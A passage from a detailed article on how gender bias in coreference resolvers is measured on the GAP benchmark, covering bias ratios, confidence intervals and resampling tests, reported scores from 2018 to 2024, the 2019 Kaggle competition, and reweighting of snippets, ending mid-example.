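No single number avoids all these problems. The bias ratio makes accurate resolvers look more alike than they are, and the ratio of shortfalls exaggerates small gaps between very accurate ones. Shannin and Brumback mainly advise publishing the underlying rates, so that readers can calculate any comparison they like. Webster and colleagues do this, as does Attree, by printing the masculine and feminine F1 scores next to the ratio.

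Even the two scores can fail to show large gaps between the pronouns, because each score is an average over many kinds of snippet. The invented resolver that did well on "she" for nurses and on "he" for physicians scored 70% on both pronouns overall. One remedy, surveyed by Han and colleagues, is to square the gap within each category and average the squares, so that opposite gaps cannot cancel. That resolver has a gap of 40 points in each occupation, so the square root of the average is also 40 points.

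### Sampling error

Webster and colleagues published their ratios to two decimal places without confidence intervals. An approximate interval is easy to work out for the accuracy ratio, which is based on just under 900 GAP test snippets per gender.

Suppose a resolver's true accuracy is p. On n randomly chosen snippets, its measured accuracy varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. For a ratio, what matters is how large this variation is relative to p, so we divide by p² and get (1 − p)/(np), which is approximately the variance of the logarithm of the measured accuracy. The feminine and masculine snippets are separate samples, so their variances add up. The standard error of ln R, where R is the accuracy ratio, is therefore

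SE = √[ (1 − p_F)/(n_F p_F) + (1 − p_M)/(n_M p_M) ]

and the 95% confidence interval runs from R × exp(−1.96 SE) to R × exp(1.96 SE). Statisticians call this technique the delta method.

If both accuracies are 60% and n is 900, each term is 0.4 / (900 × 0.6), or 0.00074. The standard error is 0.038, and the interval extends about 7.5% either side of the ratio. Other accuracies give:

| Accuracy on both genders | 95% margin around the ratio |
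|---|---|
| 20% | ±18% |
| 50% | ±9% |
| 60% | ±7.5% |
| 70% | ±6% |
| 80% | ±5% |
| 90% | ±3% |
| 95% | ±2% |

The ratio's margin of error widens as accuracy falls. Kocijan and colleagues tested simple programs that always choose the nearest, second-nearest or third-nearest name. They did not test one that chooses the fourth-nearest, because the small denominator would have amplified the noise and made the ratio inconclusive.

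The invented resolver in the previous section got 540 of 900 feminine snippets right and 600 of 900 masculine ones. Its accuracy ratio is 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.97, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. For the published programs, treating F1 as if it were accuracy gives a rough idea:

| | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolver | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
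| ProBERT | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| GREP | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The 2017 resolver almost certainly does worse on feminine snippets than on masculine ones, but ProBERT may not. The interval for GREP's ratio just excludes 1, but the ratio is not reliably lower than ProBERT's. The two ratios would have been equal if GREP's feminine F1 had been 91.7% instead of 91.1%, a difference of about six snippets in a thousand. For comparison, Attree corrected 77 labels in the same test set.

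Precision improves only with the square root of the number of snippets. To bring the margin down to 1%, a test set would need about 8,500 scored snippets per gender at 90% accuracy and about 51,000 at 60%. Detecting a gap reliably takes more snippets than shrinking the margin to the size of the gap. If a resolver's true ratio is 0.97 and the margin is 3%, only about half of all test sets will give an interval that excludes 1. Raising that to four in five would take roughly twice as many snippets.

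### Resampling and randomization tests

The formula above is for accuracy. F1 is more complicated, because choosing the wrong listed name lowers it more than leaving a pronoun unlinked. The bootstrap estimates the ratio's precision without a formula. A program draws 1,000 feminine snippets at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the masculine snippets, then computes the two F1 scores and their ratio. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the confidence interval. The program should draw whole snippets, not pronoun-name pairs, because the two pairs in a snippet depend on each other.

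Evaluators compare two resolvers with a paired bootstrap. In each repetition, the program scores both resolvers on the same draw of snippets and records the difference between their ratios. Some draws contain more hard snippets than others, but hard snippets usually lower both resolvers' scores, so much of the variation cancels out. This makes the interval for the difference narrower than if each resolver had its own draw. If the interval includes 0, the test has not shown that one ratio is higher than the other.

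A randomization test, also called a permutation test, estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if gender made no difference. The program shuffles the labels "feminine" and "masculine" among the 2,000 snippets, leaves the resolver's answers unchanged, and recomputes the ratio. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the ratio is at least as far from 1 as the observed ratio, on a logarithmic scale. To compare two resolvers, the program instead swaps their answers to each snippet with probability one half and computes the difference between their ratios.

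When the measure is accuracy, a standard test for two proportions works nearly as well on samples as large as GAP's. It divides the difference between the accuracies by its standard error, √[p_F(1 − p_F)/n_F + p_M(1 − p_M)/n_M]. For the invented resolver this gives 0.067 / 0.0227 = 2.9, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Žliobaitė cautions that a significant result does not show that the gap is large, and that a nonsignificant result does not prove that there is no gap, since the sample may have been too small.

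All these methods take the composition of the test set as given. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, show how much composition can matter, using a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. They tested the same trained model on the original biographies and on a reduced set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They then correlated the gender gap in the model's precision with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the reduced one, and a permutation test found the change significant at the 5% level. An interval calculated from the original set alone would not have revealed this, because resampling reproduces the test set's imbalance.

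### Ethayarajh's estimate of the sample needed

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that the usual test sets are too small to establish bias except in the most egregious cases. Suppose a resolver is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that do not. Ethayarajh calculates that one would need 11,903 sentences to claim with 95% confidence that this resolver is biased, which is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, the set of 3,160 sentences about occupations by Zhao and colleagues. With WinoBias, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to support the same claim.

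The calculation rests on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Each sentence contributes a number to the average. If half of the sentences are stereotypical, the number is 0 for a correct answer, 2 for an error in one half and −2 for an error in the other, and the average of these numbers is the difference between the two error rates. For a measured gap d and 95% confidence, the number of sentences has to satisfy

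n > (2σ² + 4d/3) × 3.69 / d²

where σ² is the variance of the individual numbers and 3.69 is −ln 0.025. Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance, 4. With d = 0.05, this gives (8 + 0.067) × 3.69 / 0.0025, or 11,903.

The assumption of maximal variance is far too pessimistic. Errors contribute 2 or −2 and correct answers contribute 0, so the variance is about four times the overall error rate. It reaches 4 only if the resolver gets every sentence wrong, but then both error rates are 100% and the gap assumed in the example disappears. With an error rate of 30%, the variance is 1.2 and the same formula gives about 3,600 sentences, not much more than WinoBias contains.

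| Overall error rate | Sentences needed under Bernstein's inequality | Sentences needed with an ordinary confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 30% | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 550 |

The last column uses the standard error for two proportions. Unlike Bernstein's inequality, which holds for samples of any size, this method is an approximation, but it is a good one with hundreds of sentences in each half. Ethayarajh concedes that a tighter interval may exist, and the paper's experiment also suggests that the bound is loose. The experiment estimated differences in annotator disagreement between ten genres of text, from samples as small as 100 examples. The 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, whereas intervals of the right width would miss it about one time in twenty.

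Matched sentences further reduce the number of sentences needed. WinoBias contains pairs that differ only in the pronoun, so an evaluator can compare the resolver's answers within each pair. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute to the gap. If q is the share of such pairs and d is the gap, the variance of the gap for m pairs is (q − d²)/m. If q is 10%, a gap of 5 points needs only about 150 pairs, or 300 sentences. If q is 30%, it needs about 460 pairs. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is optimistic when many of them follow the same sentence pattern. GAP lacks this advantage because its feminine and masculine snippets are different passages about different people.

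## Scores of coreference systems on natural text

In 2018, four well-known resolvers scored lower on GAP's feminine pronouns than on its masculine ones, with bias ratios between 0.82 and 0.92. A year later, the best programs reached a ratio of 0.99, but they were given the two candidate names to choose from and had trained on GAP itself. Several later papers report only a combined F1 score for both genders, so fewer bias ratios are available for newer resolvers.

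### Four resolvers in 2018

Webster and colleagues tested four resolvers that anyone could download, and kept their settings as close to the originals as possible. The oldest was the rule-based Stanford system of 2013. The others were programs by Clark and Manning (2015) and by Wiseman and colleagues (2016), and the neural resolver that Kenton Lee and colleagues published in 2017. These three had learned from OntoNotes. Webster and colleagues scored all four on GAP's development set, and again on the pronouns in the OntoNotes test set that refer to a named person:

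| Resolver | GAP, masculine F1 | GAP, feminine F1 | GAP, ratio | OntoNotes, masculine F1 | OntoNotes, feminine F1 | OntoNotes, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules, 2013 | 55.4% | 45.5% | 0.82 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning, 2015 | 58.5% | 51.3% | 0.88 | 64.3% | 63.9% | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2016 | 68.4% | 59.9% | 0.88 | 61.9% | 58.0% | 0.94 |
| Kenton Lee and colleagues, 2017 | 67.2% | 62.2% | 0.92 | 68.9% | 51.9% | 0.75 |

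The Stanford system's feminine F1 is 9.9 points below its masculine F1 on GAP but 5.5 points above it on OntoNotes. The 2017 resolver has the best ratio on GAP and by far the worst on OntoNotes, where its masculine F1 is the highest of the four and its feminine F1 the lowest. Apart from one tie, the four resolvers rank in the opposite order by ratio on the two test sets. A bias ratio therefore describes a resolver on a particular test set, and choosing a resolver for Wikipedia by its OntoNotes ratio would have led to the wrong choice.

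Some of this could be chance. The OntoNotes scores cover 2,091 masculine pronoun-name pairs and 1,095 feminine ones, but the feminine pairs come from only 104 clusters, compared with 403 for the masculine pairs. The average feminine cluster has more than ten pairs, twice as many as the average masculine one, and a resolver that attaches a woman's pronouns to the wrong name can lose most of her pairs at once. It is safer to treat each cluster as one observation. With that assumption for OntoNotes, about 900 snippets per gender for GAP, and F1 treated as if it were accuracy, the delta method gives these rough 95% intervals:

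| Resolver | GAP | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules, 2013 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.91 to 1.37 |
| Clark and Manning, 2015 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.17 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2016 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
| Kenton Lee and colleagues, 2017 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.92 |

On GAP, all four resolvers have higher F1 scores for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones. On OntoNotes, only the 2017 resolver clearly does. The Stanford system's ratio of 1.12 on OntoNotes is compatible with parity, so it is weak evidence that the system does better on feminine pronouns. But the system's intervals for the two corpora do not overlap, which suggests that its ratio does differ between them. For the 2017 resolver, the evidence of a difference is borderline.

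Webster and colleagues call the 2017 resolver's result on OntoNotes perhaps unsurprising, given how many of the corpus's examples are masculine. This imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because Clark and Manning's resolver was trained on the same text and had a ratio of 0.99. It also doesn't explain why the 2017 resolver is the least biased of the four on GAP.

The Stanford system's reversal may come from the different kinds of pronouns in the two corpora. Its rules reject any candidate whose listed gender does not match the pronoun. Most of the people in a typical OntoNotes document are men, so the rules leave few candidates for "she" and many for "he". GAP removes this advantage for "she" because both marked names have the pronoun's gender, but errors in the gender list can still cause mistakes. This explanation is a conjecture, as Webster and colleagues left the causes to later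 research and offered GAP as a better way to measure the bias.

The scoring also differed. On OntoNotes, a pronoun added a true positive if the resolver's cluster contained at least one of the person's names, and a false positive if it contained anyone else's. On GAP, a wrong name adds a false positive only if it is the other listed name.

Low recall reduced the scores of all four resolvers on GAP. Personal pronouns nearly always refer to someone in the text, but resolvers trained on OntoNotes tend to leave a pronoun unlinked when its referent is uncertain. The Stanford system had done the same on an earlier set of ambiguous pronouns, the Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset. It got 40% of them right and 30% wrong and made no decision on the other 30%, for an F1 of 47.2%, which is lower than random guessing would score.

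Webster and colleagues measured the difficulty of the snippets by counting how many of the four resolvers agreed with the human raters on each item in the development set. All four were right on 28.7% of the items, and none were right on 14.9%. They classified 75 of the items that every resolver missed. In 28, a reader has to work out who would do what in the events described, and in 20 the answer follows from complicated grammar. Another 15 depend on whom the passage is mainly about, and six require special knowledge, such as the rules of soccer. The remaining six had wrong labels or were truly ambiguous. Neither analysis separates the items by gender, so it is unclear whether the feminine half contains more of the hardest ones.

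The 2017 resolver had a ratio of 0.89 on GAP's test set, compared with 0.92 on the other set. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference gives an idea of how much the ratio can vary between samples of 2,000 snippets.

### Stronger language models, same training text

Webster and colleagues also found a hint that Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could raise the scores. They tested one trained only to translate English into German, without any coreference labels. A Transformer has many "attention heads", components that compute how strongly each word should influence the representation of every other word. For each head, Webster and colleagues selected the name with the strongest link to the pronoun. Most heads did little better than chance, but one reached an F1 of 55.0%, as good as Clark and Manning's resolver, with a ratio of 0.87.

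Joshi, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, put a much larger Transformer inside an ordinary resolver. They started from a 2018 successor to Kenton Lee and colleagues' program, which got its word vectors from an older language model called ELMo, and replaced these with BERT. They then trained the whole program on OntoNotes and scored it on GAP without giving it the candidate names. Their results are therefore the closest continuation of the 2018 measurements:

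| Resolver | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | Ratio | Feminine shortfall / masculine shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolver | 67.7% | 60.0% | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| 2018 successor with ELMo | 75.8% | 71.1% | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Same, with BERT-base | 84.4% | 81.2% | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| Same, with BERT-large | 86.9% | 83.0% | 0.95 | 1.30 |

BERT-large raised overall F1 by 11.5 points, masculine F1 by 11.1 and feminine F1 by 11.9. The ratio rose only slightly, as would be expected from higher accuracy alone, and the last column shows that the gap did not narrow relative to the remaining errors. The approximate 95% interval for BERT-large's ratio is 0.92 to 0.99. Mislabeled snippets probably account for about one percentage point of the gap, so most of it must have other causes.

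Joshi and colleagues also list a BERT version of RefReader, which had a ratio of 0.98 in Attree's table. With BERT, its scores rose to 80.3% on masculine snippets and 77.4% on feminine ones, and its ratio fell to 0.96. In these cases, a better language model greatly improved scores for both genders but did not bring the ratio to 1.

### The 2019 competition

Google put up $25,000 in prizes for a competition on GAP, held on the data science platform Kaggle as part of a workshop on gender bias in language processing. It drew 263 teams. For each of the 760 new snippets, entrants had to give three probabilities, one for each name and one for "neither", which the organizers scored by log loss. Webster and colleagues, in their account of the competition, also computed the F1 scores and bias ratios of the three prize-winners:

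| Place | Entrant | Log loss | F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attree | 0.137 | 96.2% | 0.99 |
| 2 | Wang | 0.173 | 95.7% | 0.99 |
| 3 | Abzaliev | 0.184 | 95.4% | 0.99 |

The winner was less than a point ahead of third place on F1 but well ahead on log loss. Its log loss of 0.137 corresponds to an average probability of 87% on the right answer, compared with 83% for third place's 0.184. These averages are geometric means, which confident mistakes lower sharply. The winner's main advantage was that its confidence better matched its accuracy.

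The ratios are imprecise because they are based on few snippets. According to *Gendered Pronoun Resolution using BERT and an extractive question answering formulation* (Chada, 2019), 377 of the 760 snippets were masculine and 383 were feminine, and in 74 of them the pronoun referred to neither name. That leaves about 343 scored snippets per gender. At an F1 of 96%, the ratio's margin of error is about 3%, so a measured ratio of 0.99 is compatible with a true ratio from 0.96 to 1.02.

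Accepted papers describe the methods of eleven teams, all of which used BERT. Eight fine-tuned it, continuing its training on GAP's labeled snippets. Many also combined the predictions of several models. Almost none addressed gender specifically. Abzaliev added the pronoun's gender as an input and found that it made no difference, which is understandable when both candidates have that gender.

#### The winning program

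Attree built the winner in two stages. ProBERT, the simpler stage, tags the pronoun and the two names and runs the snippet through BERT. One layer of weights then converts the 1,024 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for the pronoun into the three probabilities, ignoring the numbers for all the other words. This layer adds only about 3,000 weights to a model with hundreds of millions. Attree was surprised that the pronoun's numbers were enough, and suggested that some of BERT's attention heads learn during fine-tuning to collect the relevant information in those numbers.

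GREP adds evidence from four existing coreference programs. It runs each one on the snippet and records which mentions the program groups with the pronoun. One program is a simple rule from Webster and colleagues that looks for a name from the article's title or, failing that, one in the same grammatical role as the pronoun. GREP learns how much weight to give each program and each mention in that program's cluster, then combines the result with ProBERT's numbers.

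One test snippet says that Cyrus Ching married Anna MacIntosh and continues, "After her death, Ching married Mildred Vergosen." ProBERT gave MacIntosh a 41% probability of being the referent of "her" and Vergosen 45%, apparently failing to rule out Vergosen, whom Ching could not have married after her own death. GREP gave MacIntosh 72% and Vergosen 4%.

On the whole test set, with Attree's corrected labels, GREP fixed 121 of ProBERT's mistakes and made 48 new ones. The extra evidence helped most in the 246 snippets where the pronoun referred to neither name. ProBERT got 157 of these right, and GREP got 190.

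Attree writes that the weaknesses of the four programs, including their gender bias, did not hinder GREP. The scores only partly support this. Masculine F1 rose more than feminine F1, and the same happened in a version with the smaller BERT-base, where masculine F1 rose by 1.5 points and feminine F1 by 0.9. Evidence from resolvers that do better on "he" could well cause this, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

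The competition entry was an average of 50 GREP models. Attree used two versions of BERT, one case-sensitive and one not, with five random starting points for each. For each of the ten combinations, Attree split the labeled data into five parts and trained five models, leaving out a different part each time. The data included all of GAP and about 250 extra "neither" snippets.

When Attree scored GAP's test snippets with models that had not trained on them, the average reached an F1 of 95.1% on masculine and 94.7% on feminine snippets, a ratio of 1.00. Much of the improvement over the single GREP model's 0.97 seems to come from having about twice as much training data. With one version of BERT and one starting point, masculine F1 rose from 94.0% to 94.2%, while feminine F1 rose from 91.1% to 93.7%. Attree cautions that these are not proper test scores, because the snippets left out of training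 also determined when training stopped.

#### The comparison with people

Attree estimated human performance at an overall F1 of 96.6%, with a ratio of 0.99, by correcting labels rather than by having people take the test. The estimate reflects how often Attree thought the majority of three raters was wrong. It may overstate how well a person would do, since Attree corrected only clear mistakes and a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single rater.

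Webster and colleagues describe the best entries as close to human accuracy, but the winner's 96.2% and the human estimate of 96.6% come from different snippets. The competition used only snippets on which all three raters agreed, and on those the raters would score 100% by definition. On the original test set, a single GREP model scored about four points below the human estimate, and the average of 50 models scored about two points below.

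### Whether balanced data closed the gap

The organizers presented the competition as a test of the hypothesis that fair datasets would be enough to solve the problem of gender bias, and concluded that the results tend to support it. But any of several changes since 2018 could have raised the ratio: the programs used BERT, they had the candidate names, they trained on GAP instead of OntoNotes, and the competition snippets had cleaner labels.

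Chada, who came ninth, is a useful comparison because one of the paper's programs, CorefQA, does not receive the candidate names. It treats the task as reading comprehension. The question is the pronoun and the two words on either side of it, and the program marks the part of the passage that answers it. Chada trained CorefQA on GAP snippets in which one of the two names was right. An extended version, CorefQAExt, does receive the names and uses them to turn the answer into three probabilities.

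| | Names given | Development set, masculine / feminine F1 | Ratio | Competition snippets, masculine / feminine F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefQA | no | 88.8% / 87.8% | 0.99 | 93.2% / 91.3% | 0.98 |
| CorefQAExt | yes | 91.1% / 87.1% | 0.96 | 93.7% / 94.6% | 1.01 |
| All of Chada's models that use the names, averaged | yes | 90.9% / 89.5% | 0.98 | 94.1% / 94.0% | 1.00 |

The ratios in this table come from dividing the feminine F1 score by the masculine F1 score. Chada's own table gives CorefQA a ratio of 1.0 on the competition snippets, which does not match the F1 scores beside it.

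Without the names, a BERT program trained on GAP had a ratio of 0.99 on the development set, while Joshi and colleagues' BERT-large resolver, trained on OntoNotes, had 0.95 on the test set. This hints that the training data is one cause of the improvement, but the programs also differ in design, they were tested on different snippets, and the intervals overlap. CorefQAExt's move from 0.96 to 1.01 also shows how unstable such ratios are. Even if the training data is responsible, the reason may not be that GAP is better balanced than OntoNotes, because GAP also consists of the same kind of Wikipedia passages as the test, with the same kind of ambiguous pronoun. Webster and colleagues predicted in 2018 that training on Wikipedia-like text would raise scores.

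The organizers did not consider GAP solved. Their competition had used only the easiest of GAP's four settings, and they proposed a stricter one in which programs may not use Wikipedia, even through a language model trained on it. They also pointed out that GAP covers only certain uses of certain pronouns. They wanted tests of gender-neutral pronouns such as English "they", and of languages such as Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, in which speakers often leave the pronoun out.

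### Results since 2019

Liu, Chen and colleagues report scores by gender in *A Multi-task Learning Model for Gold-two-mention Co-reference Resolution*. Their program, Coref-MTL, learns to find the words that belong to a mention while also learning to decide whether a name and a pronoun refer to the same person. The first task is meant to teach it about grammar and position in ways that help with the second. The program is given the two names and trains on GAP's development set.

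On the test set it scored 92.65% on masculine snippets and 92.45% on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.998. The paper also gives an overall F1 of 92.72%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the F1 for all snippets has to lie between the scores for the two halves.

Liu and colleagues attribute Coref-MTL's better ratio mainly to improved handling of feminine pronouns. Its feminine F1 is higher than GREP's (about 92.5%, up from 91.1%), but its masculine F1 is lower (about 92.7%, down from 94.0%), and this drop contributed almost as much to the change in the ratio. Overall, the two programs are about equally accurate. A version of Coref-MTL trained only to link names and pronouns already had a ratio of 0.992, so the second task accounts for little of the improvement.

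Other papers use GAP but do not report separate scores for each gender. *RGAT* (2023) adds information about sentence structure to BERT and reports an F1 of 82.5% for all snippets together. It presents this as an improvement on a previous best of 80.3%, from a method whose developers came 67th in the 2019 competition. GREP had reached 92.5% four years earlier, but with a fine-tuned BERT, whereas *RGAT* leaves BERT unchanged. *RGAT* also describes the competition's winning log loss of 0.137 as "close to gender parity", but log loss does not compare the genders.

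In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) retrained five resolvers on OntoNotes under equal conditions to find out how much of the recent progress came from better designs and how much from better language models. Four could use the same language model, DeBERTa, and with its large version they scored between 78.1% and 79.9% F1 on GAP's development set. The fifth, which writes out its answers as text, used a different language model of similar size and scored 63% to 65%.

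The oldest of the five resolvers is the 2018 design that Joshi and colleagues combined with BERT. It performed about as well as its successors, so most of the apparent progress since then came from the language models. Porada and colleagues also used 10,000 random permutations to test whether differences in F1 between resolvers were significant. The same technique would show whether each resolver's gender gap was larger than expected by chance, but their tables give only one GAP score per resolver.

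| | Training text | Names given | GAP set | F1 by gender | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, BERT-large | OntoNotes | no | test | 86.9% / 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Chada, CorefQA | GAP | no | development | 88.8% / 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Attree, single GREP model | GAP | yes | test | 94.0% / 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Coref-MTL | GAP | yes | test | 92.7% / 92.5% | about 92.6% |
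| *RGAT* | GAP | yes | test | not given | 82.5% |
| Porada and colleagues, best of five | OntoNotes | no | development | not given | 79.9% |

The systems with the highest ratios in the table were trained on GAP. Most people would encounter resolvers with ordinary OntoNotes training, and the table's latest score by gender for these is from 2019. Kocijan and colleagues later rescored sixteen published models on GAP, mainly to find out how much of the gap comes from the snippets.

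Evaluators have since moved towards other comparisons. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (2026) examines three versions of Maverick, an accurate resolver from 2024, that differ only in their training text. It sorts mentions by what they refer to, such as people, places or organizations, which puts women and men in the same category. Work on large language models does separate pronouns by gender, but often uses invented sentences. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses sets of sentences about occupations to measure whether models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are as confident as they should be about masculine and feminine pronouns.

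### Whether the models had already seen GAP

Ionita and colleagues note that BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. GAP's snippets come from Wikipedia, so BERT had probably processed many of the test passages before being tested on them. The competition's 760 new snippets had the same problem because they also came from Wikipedia.

BERT was trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. Wikipedia does not mark which name a pronoun refers to, so processing a passage in training did not give BERT the answer. But an article can contain facts that settle what a pronoun refers to, such as which of two women was a man's first wife, and a language model may retain some of them.

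Chada gave BERT further training on the full text of the articles behind the snippets. Early runs showed no promising gains, and Chada suspected that BERT had already learned what it could from Wikipedia. Adding the article's title to the input made the results slightly worse. These results suggest that more training on the articles would not help much, but they do not show how much BERT gained from its original training on Wikipedia.

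BERT's original training text did not contain GAP's labels, and although many entrants trained on the whole of GAP, the competition snippets were new. Recent language models may have seen the labels in training. The labels are openly available on GitHub under a permissive license, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes, and developers commonly collect training text from public websites, including code repositories. A model that had memorized the labels would get nearly all snippets right for both genders, so its bias ratio would be close to 1 regardless of how it treated "she" and "he" in text it had never seen.

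To avoid the overlap with Wikipedia, the competition's organizers suggested that researchers either test language models not trained on Wikipedia on the existing snippets or collect new snippets of the same kind from other sources. If a model's developers do not disclose its training text, only new snippets would work, and they would have to come from text written after the model's training ended.

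## Differences between the feminine and masculine test texts

A program that picks names at random cannot favor either gender, yet Webster and colleagues measured a bias ratio of 0.90 for one on GAP's development set. The four resolvers they tested had ratios from 0.82 to 0.92, so the random program would look about as biased as they do. Its ratio is below 1 because snippets with feminine pronouns contain more names, and the right name tends to be further from the pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues corrected for both differences by weighting some snippets more than others. The correction brings the random program's ratio to 1 but barely changes the ratios of real resolvers.

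### Rules that ignore gender

The random program was one of several controls. Webster and colleagues also tested rules that pick the name nearest to the pronoun, counted in words or in steps through the sentence's grammar, and a rule that prefers a name in the same grammatical role, such as subject for subject. None of them checks whether a name is a man's or a woman's. Each rule ran twice, once choosing from all the personal names that Google's software found in the snippet and once from only the two listed names:

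| Rule | All names, masculine / feminine F1 | Ratio | Two listed names, masculine / feminine F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random name | 43.6% / 39.3% | 0.90 | 47.5% / 50.5% | 1.06 |
| Nearest in words | 50.1% / 42.4% | 0.85 | 50.6% / 47.5% | 0.94 |
| Nearest in grammar | 63.0% / 56.2% | 0.89 | 66.7% / 66.7% | 1.00 |
| Same grammatical role | 67.1% / 63.1% | 0.94 | 69.3% / 69.2% | 1.00 |

Every ratio rises when programs don't have to consider the other names. Webster and colleagues inferred that feminine pronouns in GAP have more distractors (names a program could wrongly choose) around them.

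The random program chooses between two names, so it is right about half the time, and a single run on this many snippets gives a ratio with a margin of error of roughly 9%. Its ratio of 1.06 is therefore compatible with parity, and its 0.90 could also be due to chance if it comes from a single run.

### More names, and the right one further away

Kocijan and colleagues settled the matter with their hand-marked names. They counted the names in each test snippet, ranked them by distance from the pronoun and noted where the right one came:

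| | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Names per snippet, average | 5.55 | 6.30 |
| Standard deviation | 3.18 | 3.44 |
| Rank of the right name, average | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Standard deviation | 1.19 | 1.54 |

These differences are too large to be sampling error. The gap in the number of names is about five times its standard error, and the gap in rank is about seven times its standard error.

A random pick from k names is right one time in k, so extra names lower the random program's score. Kocijan and colleagues ran the program 10,000 times on the hand-marked names to average out chance, and its accuracy on feminine snippets was 0.85 times its accuracy on masculine ones. The average numbers of names alone would suggest a ratio of 5.55 / 6.30, or 0.88. The measured ratio differs slightly because accuracy depends on the average of 1/k, to which snippets with few names contribute most.

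Rank matters in the same way for a program that always picks the nearest name, since it is right exactly when the right name is the nearest. The published accuracies of this rule and of its second-nearest and third-nearest versions therefore show how often the right name comes at each rank. If the two halves are equal in size, the shares are approximately:

| Position of the right name | Masculine snippets | Feminine snippets | Ratio |
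|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 46% | 36% | 0.78 |
| Second nearest | 33% | 29% | 0.88 |
| Third nearest | 13% | 18% | 1.35 |
| Further away | 7% | 17% | |

The nearest-name and third-nearest rules both ignore gender, yet their accuracy ratios make the first seem heavily biased against women and the second heavily biased against men. A ratio far above or below 1 can therefore come entirely from differences between the feminine and masculine texts.

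It is less clear why the feminine snippets have more names. While collecting them, Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in film and television, and plot summaries tend to name many people in a few lines. Biographies may also contribute. In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared the opening sections of English Wikipedia's biographies and found that words about family and relationships are more typical of those about women. A passage about someone's marriage or parents is likely to name relatives. Neither paper tests whether plots or relatives account for the extra names in GAP.

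### Balancing by weights

The simplest remedy would be to discard snippets until the feminine and masculine halves had the same mix. Kocijan and colleagues found that balancing either property alone this way would reduce the test set to 75% of its size, and balancing both would reduce it to below 70%. Swapping the genders in each snippet would keep them all, but in encyclopedia text it can produce false statements, such as men giving birth. So they left the texts unchanged and weighted the snippets differently.

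Like their accuracy ratio, the method uses only the snippets in which one of the listed names is right. Each of these n snippets gets a weight w. A resolver's weighted accuracy on one gender is the total weight of the snippets it gets right divided by the total weight of all snippets of that gender. The weighted bias ratio is the feminine weighted accuracy divided by the masculine one. The weights have to meet four conditions:

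- All the weights add up to n, so the average weight is 1.
- The feminine weights have the same total as the masculine ones, n/2.
- No weight is negative, because a negative weight would reward wrong answers.
- Within each group of snippets that share a listed property, the feminine weights have the same total as the masculine ones.

For GAP, the last condition groups snippets by how many names they contain and, separately, by whether the right name is the nearest, second nearest, and so on. A snippet with five names, the second nearest of which is right, belongs to two groups, and its weight has to help balance both.

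Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, and some would do damage. If a few snippets carried most of the weight, a resolver's ratio would depend on whether it happened to get those few right. Kocijan and colleagues therefore look for weights that keep the weighted accuracy close to the ordinary accuracy for any resolver, whichever snippets it gets right. For a resolver that gets k snippets of one gender right, the discrepancy is greatest if those are the k heaviest or the k lightest. Adding up these worst cases for every k leads, apart from a constant, to the sum of the larger weight in every pair of snippets of the same gender. The quantity to minimize is

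Σ max(w_i, w_j) over all feminine pairs + Σ max(w_i, w_j) over all masculine pairs

This sum is smallest when the weights within each gender are equal, and it grows as they become more uneven. Kocijan and colleagues describe minimizing the sum as minimizing the upper bound on the added noise. Strictly, this minimizes the total of the worst cases over all values of k, so other weights could give a lower bound for a particular k.

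The four conditions are linear in the weights, but the maximum of two weights is not. The standard solution is to introduce an extra variable m for each pair, require m ≥ w_i and m ≥ w_j, and minimize the sum of the m's. Minimizing pushes each m down to the larger of its two weights. The result is a linear program, a type of problem for which reliable solvers exist, and Kocijan and colleagues used the one in Matlab. Each gender has nearly 900 scored snippets and therefore about 390,000 pairs.

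### An example with eight snippets

Suppose a test set has four masculine snippets, three with two names and one with four, and four feminine snippets, one with two names and three with four. Choosing a name at random is right half the time with two names and a quarter of the time with four. The expected accuracy is therefore 43.75% on the masculine snippets and 31.25% on the feminine ones, a feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.71.

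The weights must add up to 4 for each gender, and the two-name snippets must have the same total weight in both. One solution is:

| | Snippets | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, two names | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
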